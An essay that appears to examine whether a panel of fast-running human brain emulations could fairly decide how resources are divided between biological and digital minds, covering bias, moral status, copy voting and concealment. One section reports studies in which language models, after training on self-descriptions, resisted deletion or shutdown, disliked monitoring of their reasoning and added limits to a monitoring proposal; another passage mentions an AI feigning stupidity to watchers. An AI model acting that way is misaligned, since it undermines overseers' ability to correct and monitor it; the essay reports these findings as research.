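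But the members of special assemblies may not have been neutral either, because many could hope to sit in the new legislature. Assemblies whose members knew they would sit in it scored highest, although there are only 26 of these and the gap is small. A panel whose members expect to be released with full rights would be in a similar position. Elster himself concluded that framers' personal interests mattered less than the interests of the people they represented, which suggests that operators should worry about loyalty to other digital minds at least as much as about selfishness. Constitution-makers also have to satisfy rival parties, and sometimes voters in a referendum, whereas nobody on the panel represents biological humans.

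### Language models that learn a new description of themselves

Researchers can change what a language model says about itself, and perhaps what it believes, and see which of its other answers change. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) used 600 examples to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is conscious and has feelings. The examples did not cover the 20 preferences they then tested. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and dislike of people monitoring its reasoning, and said it deserved moral consideration. When they asked it to help draft a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added limits. It remained cooperative, and acted on its new preferences only when they invited it to.

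One reader on LessWrong argued that almost none of this was a new preference. On this view, GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI, and after the training it applied them to itself. The reader proposed testing this by asking the original model what would be good or bad for an imaginary AI that was definitely conscious. Operators could ask donors the equivalent question before the scan and compare their answers with what the emulations say later.

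Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, taught five models only what "I" refers to and removed any mention of wants or values from the training examples. Models that learned to identify with their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete those weights. Resistance to ending the running program rose by 52 points in models that identified with it, but resistance to replacing the model's goal rose by only 8 points in models that identified with that goal. The models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, and 18 per cent if the replacement was an unrelated system.

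A false identity can have a similar effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), a model told that it was a competitor's product usually began to favour the competitor. In ratings of job candidates and software, models favoured the option linked to their supposed identity about 66 per cent of the time. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased reduced this to 65 per cent.

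A language model is a very different kind of mind from an emulation. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which conscious beings want to survive, so it may be repeating what such a being would be expected to say. Most of these experiments also recorded choices in imaginary situations, and models' choices are often inconsistent. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 8.3 per cent of the 48 combinations of model and category it covered. An emulation would inherit her donor's settled wish to live, and learning that she is an emulation would change only what she has to do to satisfy it.

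### Why more deliberators would not help

Suppose the operators ask each panel member what percentage of future resources should go to digital lives. Her answer has three parts:

report = unbiased judgement + shared tilt + individual error

The unbiased judgement is the average conclusion such a panel would reach if its members knew everything they know now but had no stake. The *shared tilt* is how far the stake moves all of them in the same direction. Individual error comes from anything particular to one member, such as her temperament or the books she read first.

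If individual errors are independent and typically about 15 points, averaging the reports of *n* members reduces the error to about 15 divided by the square root of *n*. Averaging does not reduce a 5-point bias that all the members share.

| Members | Individual error left in the average | Shared tilt | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.0 |

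The tilt hardly matters for a single deliberator, because her individual error is so much larger, but it accounts for nearly all the error in the combined answer of 2,000. If the unbiased answer were 40 per cent, they would together report almost exactly 45, and the operators might take the precision of the result as proof that it was right.

The 5 points are only an illustration. In the mock lawsuit, players who knew their roles from the start were $18,500 apart on a claim of $100,000. If both sides were equally biased, each was off by about 9 points. A real panel's tilt could be close to zero or negative, depending on the question and on what its members expected from the operators. If members' tilts differed, the differences would average out like any other individual error, leaving only the shared part.

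Twenty people who have spent centuries together would also share mistakes unrelated to their stake. If their individual errors had a correlation of 0.1, the error in the average of their twenty reports would be 5.7 points instead of 3.4, and adding members could not bring it below 4.7. A panel of biological humans who talked only to one another would have the same problem.

Everyone on the panel has the same stake, so to measure the tilt the operators would need to compare the panel with similar people who have none. If they compared twenty emulations with twenty unrelated biological humans, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 4.7 points, so they could easily miss a tilt of 5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 140 people in each group. Comparing each emulation with her own donor would take fewer people,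 because the two share most of their quirks. But even a donor who survived the scan would have had one year to think instead of a thousand, which could also explain a difference in their conclusions.

### A thousand years of argument

Long argument could remove this bias. Panel members would know about self-serving bias, and any of them could build a reputation by exposing it in the others. They could return to an argument a century later, when they had forgotten which side they wanted to win. They could also use methods that work on biological humans, such as listing the weaknesses of their own case, and repeat the exercise every year. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) asked people in the mock lawsuit to do this before negotiating, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

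But more material also gives a biased reader more to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate in a simulated dispute in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself, and strikes lasted longer when the two sides were more biased. Giving the negotiators more background information increased the bias. By the end of the year, the panel would have more background information on its question than any group before it.

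Bias in that experiment did shrink after the two sides had bargained. Each negotiator had faced an opponent who wanted the opposite result and had strong reason to point out weaknesses in her case. The panel can assign a member to argue for biological humans, but she would share the others' stake and have to go on living with them afterwards.

Argument is also better at correcting some distortions than others. Self-serving reasoning often relies on bad arguments, which a patient critic can find. Loyalty to digital minds need not involve any mistake in logic, so there may be nothing for the critic to refute. A conspirator who lies has plenty of time to confess over a thousand years, but also enough time to start believing what she has been saying in public.

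Even a weak tendency could change the tilt substantially over such a long period. If each decade of discussion removed 1 per cent of the remaining tilt, 5 points would shrink to 1.8 by the end of the year. If each decade added 1 per cent, they would grow to 13.5. Nobody knows which is more likely, or whether the rate would stay the same. The laboratory experiments were short, and the 28 years between the draft lottery and the last interviews are less than 3 per cent of the time the panel would have.

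The operators could not tell from the panel's agreement alone whether self-interest had shaped its conclusions. If the members began divided and ended unanimously in favour of digital rights, they might have found the truth or persuaded one another of a convenient mistake. A conclusion against their own interests, such as strict limits on their computing power, would be easier to trust, unless they had reached it to please the operators.

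## Whether the stake is a bias to remove or a claim to count

Suppose the operators discovered that the stake had moved the panel's answer from 40 per cent to 45. They might subtract the 5 points as a self-serving bias. Or they might leave the answer alone because the members had represented people whose interests would otherwise have been overlooked. The choice depends on whether the members are only working for biological humanity or are also among the people whose interests the verdict has to respect.

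### Working for someone else

Biological humans do not have centuries to work out their own values, so they might appoint faster minds to do it for them, as a family appoints a trustee to manage an inheritance. A trustee who sincerely concludes, after long study, that he deserves a tenth of the money has still broken his mandate, even if he is poor and would spend it well. If the panel members are agents of this kind, a verdict that favours digital minds for the members' own sake breaks their mandate too.

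An old legal rule for such cases is that no one should judge their own cause. The English judge Edward Coke applied it in Dr Bonham's Case in 1610. London's College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and it kept half of such fines. Coke objected that the College was acting as both judge and party. The rule applies without proof that the stake changed the judgement, so it would suit operators who have no good way to measure the panel's bias.

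But courts set the rule aside when every available judge has a stake. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over cancelled pay rises. The Supreme Court heard the case although its own members' pay was at issue, because every federal judge had the same interest. The panel's question may be similar, because biological humans could lose as much from a verdict for digital lives as emulations could lose from one against them. A biological panel that kept 95 per cent of everything for biological humans would then deserve the same suspicion.

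The wording of the mandate also matters. If the operators had asked what biological humans would want after long reflection, an answer that reflected the emulations' own wishes would be wrong, however fair the resulting division. But they asked how humanity *should* divide its resources, and a large share for digital minds might be the correct answer. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, imagines ancient Greeks who build a machine to work out what they would want if they were wiser. They look at the result before acting on it and are horrified that it includes no glorious deaths in battle. Operators who rejected a surprising verdict as a breach of the mandate could be making the same mistake.

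### A say for everyone affected

When political theorists ask who should take part in a decision, they often start from the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. A rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone the decision binds. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that neither fits every case. But the panel members qualify under both, because the verdict would govern their rights and perhaps their survival.

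The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle would give everyone everywhere a vote on everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anybody. In a paper collected in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), he recalls that Robert Dahl, who had called the principle very likely the best available, had a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections. Dahl found this implication of the principle uncomfortable but told his readers not to dismiss it as absurd.

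Goodin suspects that people who resist extending the vote are mostly protecting a privilege. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper trusted that middle-class men who gained the vote would help poorer men gain it, but the new middle-class voters were slow to do so. Biological humans hold all the votes today, so emulations would have reason to expect similar treatment.

In another paper in Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither principle excludes artificial minds as such. To qualify, a mind must have interests of the right kind and be capable of political judgement or action. They leave open whether AI will ever meet these conditions. An emulation who thinks and feels as her donor did would meet them from the start.

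But a right to a say is much less than a right to decide alone. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* distinguishes giving all affected people an equal chance to take part from giving each person influence in proportion to her stake. Under the second rule, even if each of the twenty panel members had 1,000 times as much at stake as a typical biological human, together they would have the weight of 20,000 people among about eight billion, yet the operators have given them the whole decision. The all-affected principle supports the emulations' claim to be heard, but it also rules out letting only emulations decide.

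It also doesn't justify the extra 5 points. If the members would have concluded 40 per cent without a stake, and they reasoned well, they had already given digital interests their proper weight. Adding 5 points for those interests would count them twice. The members could fairly press for more if everyone understood that they were bargaining for their own side, but then biological humans would need somebody to bargain for them too.

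The beings with most at stake may be digital minds that do not exist yet. In Bowman's collection, Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that future people should have guardians who vote in their interests. The twenty emulations might seem natural guardians for future digital minds. But Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle, when combined with such guardians, lead to total utilitarianism, or totalism. Adopting one of those versions with guardians would settle much of the panel's question before the panel met.

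### Whether an emulation is her donor's equal

An emulation's claim is as strong as a biological human's only if her interests matter as much. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status when they differ only in what they are made of (the *principle of substrate non-discrimination*) or only in how they came into existence (the *principle of ontogeny non-discrimination*). Shulman and Bostrom use these principles to test arrangements between humans and digital minds.

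An emulation differs from her donor in both origin and material, so neither principle alone covers the pair. Suppose a machine used the same scan to build a living body with an exact copy of the donor's brain. This living copy would differ from the donor only in origin and from the emulation only in material, so it would have the same status as each of them. An exact emulation therefore has her donor's status, provided she has the same experiences, which biological theorists of consciousness deny.

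Equal status does not settle how much she should get. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives several reasons for treating equals differently. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, and parents may put their own child first. The law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage others from making them. The panel members would also no longer be exact copies by the end of the year. Running 1,000 times faster might strengthen their claim to computing power, and being able to copy themselves might weaken their claim to reproduce freely.

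Bostrom and Shulman also mention theories in which relationships affect moral status itself. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren held that babies and pets gain status from their ties to people. She also held that certain mental capacities are sufficient without such ties, so an emulation with those capacities would have moral status even if her family no longer loved her.

Even a being with full moral status may not judge her own case. Coke held that the physicians who fined Bonham could not be judges in their own case, though nobody doubted that they were persons. The two principles are a good reason to count emulations' interests in the verdict, but they don't give emulations the right to decide it.

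### Favouring one's own kind

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives biological humans a reason to resist even if digital minds matter. *Humanity's End* (Agar 2010) argues that the value of some experiences depends on one's species, which gives us strong reason to remain human. Shulman and Bostrom cite the book for a further argument, that we have moral reason not to create *posthumans* because, once they existed, they would have the dominant claim to scarce resources. Posthumans are beings with some combination of higher moral status, more power and a greater capacity for well-being than ours. The reason not to create them may be human-relative, meaning that it applies to us because we are human, just as a mother has a reason to feed her own child first that a stranger does not share.

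In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2013) maintains that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible and that it would be bad to create them, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people whenever they would gain enough from it, not just in emergencies. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that such beings are possible but denies that the risk to ordinary people makes creating them wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) examines Agar's claim that even a moderate probability of such harm is enough to make prevention a duty. The question in its title could be asked of any biological human who judges the matter.

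Emulations may not be the beings Agar fears. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he calls an enhancement radical if it raises someone's abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. An emulation running at ordinary speed has the same abilities as her donor. The panel's members probably do count as radically enhanced, since they think 1,000 times faster than any biological human and live for 1,000 years, but thinking faster does not clearly give anyone a higher moral status. Agar's argument is also about whether to create such beings. It could support a decision not to scan the donors, or a verdict against creating billions more digital minds, but it gives little guidance on how to treat twenty who already exist.

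Shulman and Bostrom accept that some partiality is normal, since states are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But people once used similar privileges, now discredited, to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Anyone who wants a special privilege for humans therefore has to ask whether it resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. A defender could argue that very different kinds of mind deserve different treatment, but this would not exclude emulations, whose minds are like ours. A defender could also argue that we owe more to members of our own communities, but digital minds might belong to those communities as advisers or colleagues, and some emulations would have children in them.

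This history does not refute Agar, because some forms of partiality, such as loyalty to one's family, have survived the same scrutiny. But he must explain why favouring one's species is more like favouring one's family than one's race. Relative reasons also work in both directions, which is a further problem for biological humans. If humans may favour humans, then emulations may presumably favour emulations, and the panel's tilt would be legitimate loyalty. If emulations count as human, any privilege for humans covers them too. Agar's argument may justify biological humans in refusing to let the panel decide, but it cannot show that a loyal panel has made a mistake.

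He also argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* that cognitively enhanced beings would probably be better than us at judging relative moral status, and that sufficiently enhanced ones would probably conclude that their own was higher than ours. The beings best able to judge relative moral status might therefore also have the most to gain from the judgment.

A privilege for existing humans could still be part of a reasonable compromise, like the unequal split in which they keep a tiny share of vast resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

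### Counting copies

If every copy counts fully, whoever makes the most copies wins. If the panel doubled every month and had enough computers, it would outnumber eight billion biological humans after 29 months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their production or give up one person, one vote.

Such restrictions need not reflect prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same rules if we could reproduce as digital minds do. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births. They might require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. And if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop the candidate with the most clones from winning every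 election. The proposal that copies share their creator's vote would do this. If a panel member turned herself into 1,024 people, they would share her one vote.

Vote-sharing is easiest to defend just after the copying, when the copies agree about nearly everything and lose little by having one vote between them. After three centuries apart, they might have different friends and opposing convictions. One of them could fairly ask why she only has a thousandth of a vote because of something her original did, when human children do not share their parents' votes. An emulation whose owner copied her against her will would also lose most of her vote. And the rule would not restrain a company that designed loyal minds from scratch, since they would not be copies of any voter.

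Copying may also multiply claims to welfare, though philosophers disagree about whether it does. In Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019), programmers can continue the life of Alice, a dying 21-year-old, as an emulation. They can run her life many times on isolated computers, or run the lives of many different people once each. If the value of lives simply adds up, the two options are equally good, and copying Alice is probably cheaper. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people, and considers the stronger view that repeating her life adds nothing. A copy with only a small difference, such as occasionally seeing a slightly different shade of red, would add little more than an exact repeat.

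Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If they are right, someone could create enormous claims on resources by replaying one happy life, whereas on Kent's intuition replays would create hardly any new claims. The disagreement would matter less for copies of the panel's members, whose lives would soon differ because they would talk to different people.

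### Whose values to start from

Even if the operators leave these questions to the panel, they have already chosen its members, and that choice may decide the answers. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) describe the same difficulty in democratic theory. Before a community can vote on who should belong to it, somebody must decide who may vote. Frederick Whelan, whom Goodin quotes in Bowman's collection, admitted that every democracy depends on earlier decisions about membership that were inescapably undemocratic.

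*Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal for guiding a superintelligent AI, also has this circularity. The AI would do what existing humans would want, to the extent that their wishes agreed, if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. The starting population is every living human, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals, the dead or any other intelligent beings in the universe.

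Yudkowsky argues that including animals from the start might be an irreversible mistake. If humans would decide on reflection that animals deserve a say, the AI could still give them one. There is also a political reason to start with living people, because unlike the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, they can withdraw their support or fight for control of the AI.

Emulations fit awkwardly into this scheme. Yudkowsky would include frozen people whom doctors could one day revive, and an emulation of someone who died in the scanner seems at least as alive as a frozen person. But if the person survived the scan, including both her and her emulation would give her values two places at the start, unless the two shared one.

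Yudkowsky worries that most people might, even on reflection, want it to be legal to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, the AI would separately work out what the project's contributors would want and let them veto the result. After a veto, it would try again without the parts of anyone's reasoning that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. Digital minds would be safe under this plan only if the contributors cared about them.

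Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, considers this too great a risk. An AI needs a starting population before it can calculate what anyone would want, so it cannot work out for itself whose wishes to start from. Moret therefore proposes *sentientist* extrapolated volition, which would include every being that can feel. Moret compares Yudkowsky's version with one that starts only from men. Men who reflected for long enough might give women's interests full weight, but nobody would accept a plan that relied on it.

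The same comparison counts against the twenty-donor panel. Its members are all emulations, so biological humans' interests would affect the verdict only to the extent that the members cared about them.

Including every sentient being raises the problem of numbers again. If an AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. Moret would prevent this by having the AI serve only the beings that exist at each moment. Their considered wishes would determine which new minds it created, and the new minds' wishes would then count too. In a forum thread on the proposal, Moret responded to the fear that ants or dust mites would outvote everyone else by saying that the AI would follow what these animals would want after reflection, not what they want now. This is only mildly reassuring because nobody knows what an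 ant would want after reflection.

Moret uses the all-affected principle to answer the objection that most voters would reject the plan. Moret argues that animals and digital minds are affected too, so a vote among humans alone is not fully democratic, but concedes that pushing to include them could provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off.

All these proposals require someone to choose the starting population without help from the deliberation. The choice would matter less if different groups reached the same verdict. If a biological panel and an emulated one both gave digital lives 40 per cent, nobody would need to settle which panel had the right to decide. But if the biological panel gave them 10 per cent and the emulated one 45, the operators would favour whichever panel they asked to choose between the two answers.

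### What only an emulation can know

Even operators who regard emulations purely as agents have a reason to listen to them. A panel member knows what it is like to return from a month's pause and find her friends 83 years older. She can report whether the pause itself bothered her and whether she minds depending on a computer that someone else owns, while her donor could only have guessed. Like the men with low draft numbers, she may understand the matter better than people who have no stake in it, and disagree with them for that reason.

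Her testimony does not help the operators answer the most important question, whether emulations are conscious, because an unconscious copy would say the same. If she is conscious, she has evidence of it that she cannot share. Once the operators assume that she is conscious, her testimony becomes valuable evidence of what an emulation's life is like. It is much weaker evidence about minds designed from scratch, whose pleasures and wishes may be nothing like hers.

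Yudkowsky suggests trusting changes of moral view that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The operators could look for signs of each. If a panel member changed her mind because she learned something, she should usually be able to say what it was, and a biological human who believed her should shift somewhat toward her view. Suppose she reports that being paused is harmless but that having her speed changed without warning is terrifying. Her report would support a rule against unannounced changes of speed, but it would not explain why she now thinks that trillions of future digital minds should get half the galaxy.

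If a panel member is really learning, some of her discoveries should also hurt her case. If she made ten independent discoveries, each as likely to help her case as to hurt it, the chance that all ten helped would be about one in a thousand. But the odds may not have been even, because her donor might have underestimated emulations' needs in every respect, as comfortable people often underestimate the needs of the poor. In that case, an honest panel member would report ten discoveries in her own favour.

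Self-understanding is harder to check in a biological human than in an emulation. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to ban green shoes and believes his motives are good. Then he sees a printout of his emotions and finds that he is bitter towards the people who wear them. Operators with good enough tools could give an emulation a similar printout. She might reconsider her support for digital rights if she saw that it rose whenever she thought about deletion. If she kept her view, the operators still wouldn't know whether it was a bias, since someone can be afraid of an injustice and right about it.

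Earlier versions of the panel might help as well. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier state of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. The operators could restart a copy of a panel member from her first day and ask her to assess the arguments that persuaded her later self. If the copy found them unconvincing, the later self's views might have drifted through loyalty or habit rather than evidence. But the copy would already know that she was an emulation, so she could share the bias that was there from the start. To remove that bias, the operators would need a deliberator who did not know she was an emulation, and she could not tell them what it is like to live knowingly as one.

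## Whether emulations could be kept from knowing what they are

Operators might try *concealment*, meaning any arrangement that keeps emulations from learning that they are emulations. This is easier at first, because a new emulation believes she is the original until she learns otherwise.

### A planet that does philosophy for itself

One argument for concealment comes from an online debate about why an advanced civilisation might simulate another. A participant imagined a civilisation that had enormous computing power but could not do philosophy, so it simulated people who could and took their results. The participant thought it would be safer to simulate a whole planet than a few philosophers in a room. People who wake up in an obviously artificial place know that someone has created them to do a job, and they can use that knowledge to deceive their creator. People on what appears to be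 their native planet want the answers for themselves. Even if they suspect that someone is watching, they probably care more about finding the answers than about misleading the watchers.

A critic replied that anyone who can steal the philosophy can also steal the philosopher, and that the philosopher is the better choice because fewer of its parts are a mystery. The critic added that if one human is clever enough to endanger the watchers, a planet full of humans is more dangerous, and its inhabitants might also build an AI that gives the watchers a harmful "solution to philosophy". The defender of the simulated planet idea would stop the simulation before that point, and expected the watchers to see into every simulated computer. The critic doubted that the watchers could tell a stupid AI from one pretending to be stupid.

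The defender also argued that an isolated group might fail without any deceit, by sincerely announcing that it had solved philosophy and handing over nonsense. Philosophers have always had a civilisation around them to teach them, argue with them and give them a reason to work, and nobody knows how much of this a group of twenty people would need.

The argument has a gap when applied to the twenty-donor panel. People who believe they are biological humans, and do philosophy for themselves, have a biological human's stake in how humanity divides its resources. The critic similarly argued that humans have produced plenty of philosophy that benefits them when others adopt it.

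Suppose a verdict for digital lives would help an emulation exactly as much as it would hurt a biological human. If *p* is a deliberator's confidence that she is an emulation, her expected gain from that verdict, as a fraction of what a known emulation would gain, is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

An emulation who knows what she is has a stake of 1, while one who is certain she is biological has a stake of −1, which is equally large but favours the other side. The stake is zero only at *p* = ½, when she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Operators who want an impartial panel should therefore want its members to be undecided, because convincing them that they are biological would make them no more impartial than telling them the truth.

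### Three grades of concealment

With a *planted false belief*, the operators make an emulation think she is a biological human living an ordinary life. With *silence*, they neither tell her what she is nor lie about it, and she is free to work it out. With *agreed uncertainty*, the donor consents before the scan to a period in which neither she nor her emulation will know which of them she is. The same five clues could reveal the truth to an emulation under any of these methods.

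| Clue | Planted false belief | Silence | Agreed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the scan | Operators erase or replace it | The donor must not have known when the scan would happen | Donor and emulation both remember it |
| Ageing | Her simulated body grows old and dies | Her body has to age, or she will notice | The period has to end before ageing matters |
| Dates | Operators invent the news and history | She sees no reliable calendar | Both count the days from waking |
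| Outsiders | Simulated people play them | No live contact | No live contact for either |
| The project | She must think it has not begun | She may know of it, but not whether she is in it | She knows everything except which one she is |

A planted belief requires the most work. *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (Chalmers, 2024) considers a suggestion that simulators could build one city and nothing beyond it. If Chalmers returned to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, those memories would have to come from a detailed model of San Francisco. A long video call with a friend in California would need something close to a full simulation of the friend. The friend would mention other people, and they would appear on video too. Chalmers finds it hard to see a natural stopping point between simulating one person in a room for a few minutes and simulating most of the Earth.

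Operators would not have to fabricate an emulation's memories from before the scan, because her donor really lived them. But they would have to simulate the people she contacts afterwards, such as the sister she telephones the next morning. If twenty emulations at human speed need about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, as the LessWrong analysis estimated, 2,000 would need all of them. That would allow each member of a panel of twenty 99 emulated acquaintances, with no chips left to speed anyone up. Simpler imitations might be enough for shopkeepers, but are unlikely to be enough for someone she knows as well as her husband.

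Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, imagines simulators with far greater computing power. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, compared with perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ for a human brain. The simulators could leave out microscopic detail until someone was about to observe it. If a person noticed an anomaly anyway, the simulators could edit her brain or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier.

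Editing a deliberator's thoughts would defeat the purpose of asking her. If the operators removed her doubts about her own nature, they might also remove ideas about consciousness that belonged in the verdict. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) raises a similar problem for research simulations. He points out that changing simulated people's psychology, for example so that they no longer want to build simulations, may make the results irrelevant to the researchers' question.

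The operators would also be too slow to do the editing themselves. In the hour it took to read a suspicious diary entry, the emulation who wrote it would have nearly six weeks to show it to her friends, so a machine would have to do the watching. The blog essay *Don't Fear The Simulators* supposes that anyone able to simulate a planet would have a monitor that understood everything happening on it. The monitor could read in the newspaper about any planned test of whether the world was simulated, and then fake the result. But if a monitor could follow every argument on the panel, the operators might ask it for the verdict instead of using the panel.

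The length of the deliberation is another obstacle. An emulation of someone scanned at 50 could pass as a biological human for about forty years, which the computer would simulate in fifteen days. To fill the calendar year, the operators would have to run 25 such lifetimes one after another, perhaps passing each life's papers to the next as the work of dead philosophers, and no single emulation would have reflected for a thousand years. The operators could instead tell the panel that medicine had abolished ageing, but people who believed that would find it easy to believe in emulation too.

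If each of twenty members had a one in a thousand chance of discovering the truth in any given decade, the chance that at least one of them would find out within a hundred decades would be 86 per cent. If each member's chance were one in ten thousand, it would still be 18 per cent. These figures assume that the risk stays constant, but it would probably rise as the invented history grew longer and harder to keep consistent.

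Operators would find it easier to say nothing than to deceive an emulation about what she is, but their silence would also give her a clue. They could easily tell a biological human that she is biological, and would have no obvious reason to withhold that good news. Their silence is uninformative only if they treat biological participants the same way. An emulation might also remember lying down in the scanner. If she knows that scanning destroys the brain, as current methods do, she can be sure that anyone who wakes up with that memory is an emulation.

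If participants agree not to know whether they are emulations, nobody has to be given a false history, but the donors must survive the scan. All twenty donors would then have to live together in rooms that matched the simulated ones. Conversations in the two sets of rooms would soon diverge, though the differences need not reveal which set was simulated. The emulations would live through a month in 43 minutes of real time, while the donors would need the whole month. Biological humans would tolerate only limited isolation, and they could not live long enough to complete the thousand years.

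### Twenty emulations and one donor

Suppose a donor knows that the operators will run twenty emulations from her single scan, and that she and all of them will wake in identical rooms. Someone who wakes up remembering the scanner could be the donor or any of the twenty emulations. If she considers these 21 possibilities equally likely, her confidence that she is an emulation should be 20/21, or about 95 per cent. By the earlier formula, her stake would be about 90 per cent of what it would be if the operators had told her that she was an emulation.

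The philosopher Adam Elga gives the standard defence of equal weighting in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, a villain named Dr. Evil receives a message from people who never lie. They have made a duplicate of him whose experiences exactly match his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and should surrender. His memories of an evil childhood cannot tell him which he is, because the duplicate has them too.

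Elga supports this with a story about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads they let only Al wake, and if it lands tails they let only the duplicate wake. Al knows the plan in advance. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still put heads at 10 per cent. Let *a* be the confidence that a waking man would have in being Al if both men had woken. Once he learns that only one of them woke, his confidence in heads should be

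0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

This comes to 10 per cent only when *a* is one half, so he must have given the two identities equal weight.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) call the argument circular in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*. The man who wakes has learned that his identity is now linked to the result of the coin toss. If *a* were 90 per cent, the formula would give heads a probability of 50 per cent, which he could accept without contradicting himself. Only someone who already believes in equal weighting has to keep the probability of heads at 10 per cent. Azhar and colleagues still regard equal weighting as a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity.

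Others reject even the default. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks that not knowing who you are is more like not knowing whether there will be a nuclear attack this century than like not knowing where a roulette ball will land. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same chance, but nobody has good reason to put an exact probability on the attack. Al might therefore do better to have a range of confidence, such as 20 to 80 per cent. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) raises the question of how to count an endless series of copies in which each differs very slightly from the one before, or copies made at different times. Operators would face a small version of this problem if they started some emulations a week late or adjusted a few of them.

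*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) makes the most radical objection. If you wake without a clock, you can estimate the time from what you know about how long you sleep. But if you know everything about the rooms and the people in them, and wonder only which person you are, you have no further fact to reason from. Adlam concludes that any consistent answer is then rational. Bets would not settle the matter, because how someone bets depends on what she wants. If all 21 people bet at even odds that they are emulations, twenty will win and the donor will lose. Someone who wants as many winners as possible should take the bet, and someone who cares only about the donor's bank balance should refuse it.

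None of these critics gives an emulation any reason to think she is probably biological. Adlam would permit her to think so, but the operators need all twenty emulations to choose that belief and keep it for centuries. The calculation applies only while all 21 people have the same experiences. If the donor's head hurts after the scan and the emulations' heads do not, any of them who knows about this difference can tell whether she is the donor or an emulation.

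Under equal weighting, running one emulation per donor, as in the basic example, would lower a deliberator's confidence that she was an emulation to 50 per cent and remove the stake, as long as the donors survived. But the operators could not then correct their mistakes by secretly rewinding an emulation. Elga applies his principle to repeated moments as well as repeated people, so a man who knows he will wake twice in the night, and will forget the first waking, should think it equally likely that he is in either one. If the operators rewound an emulation's first morning nine times, that morning would happen ten times on the computer and once in her donor's life. If she knew they did this, she should be 91 per cent confident that she was the emulation.

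### The question that gives the panel away

An emulation who remembers no scan could still become suspicious by reasoning, for instance from Bostrom's simulation argument, which applies to everybody. Let *x* be the average number of times a civilisation simulates its own history, including civilisations that never do it. If all these histories have similar populations, the fraction of people with human experiences who live in simulations is *x*/(*x* + 1). If one civilisation in a thousand ran a million simulations and the rest ran none, *x* would be 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of such people would be simulated.

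Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run these simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. He suggests dividing our confidence roughly equally between the three. A deliberator who followed this advice would be about one-third confident that she was simulated. If she took that as her confidence that she was an emulation, she would have a third of a biological human's stake.

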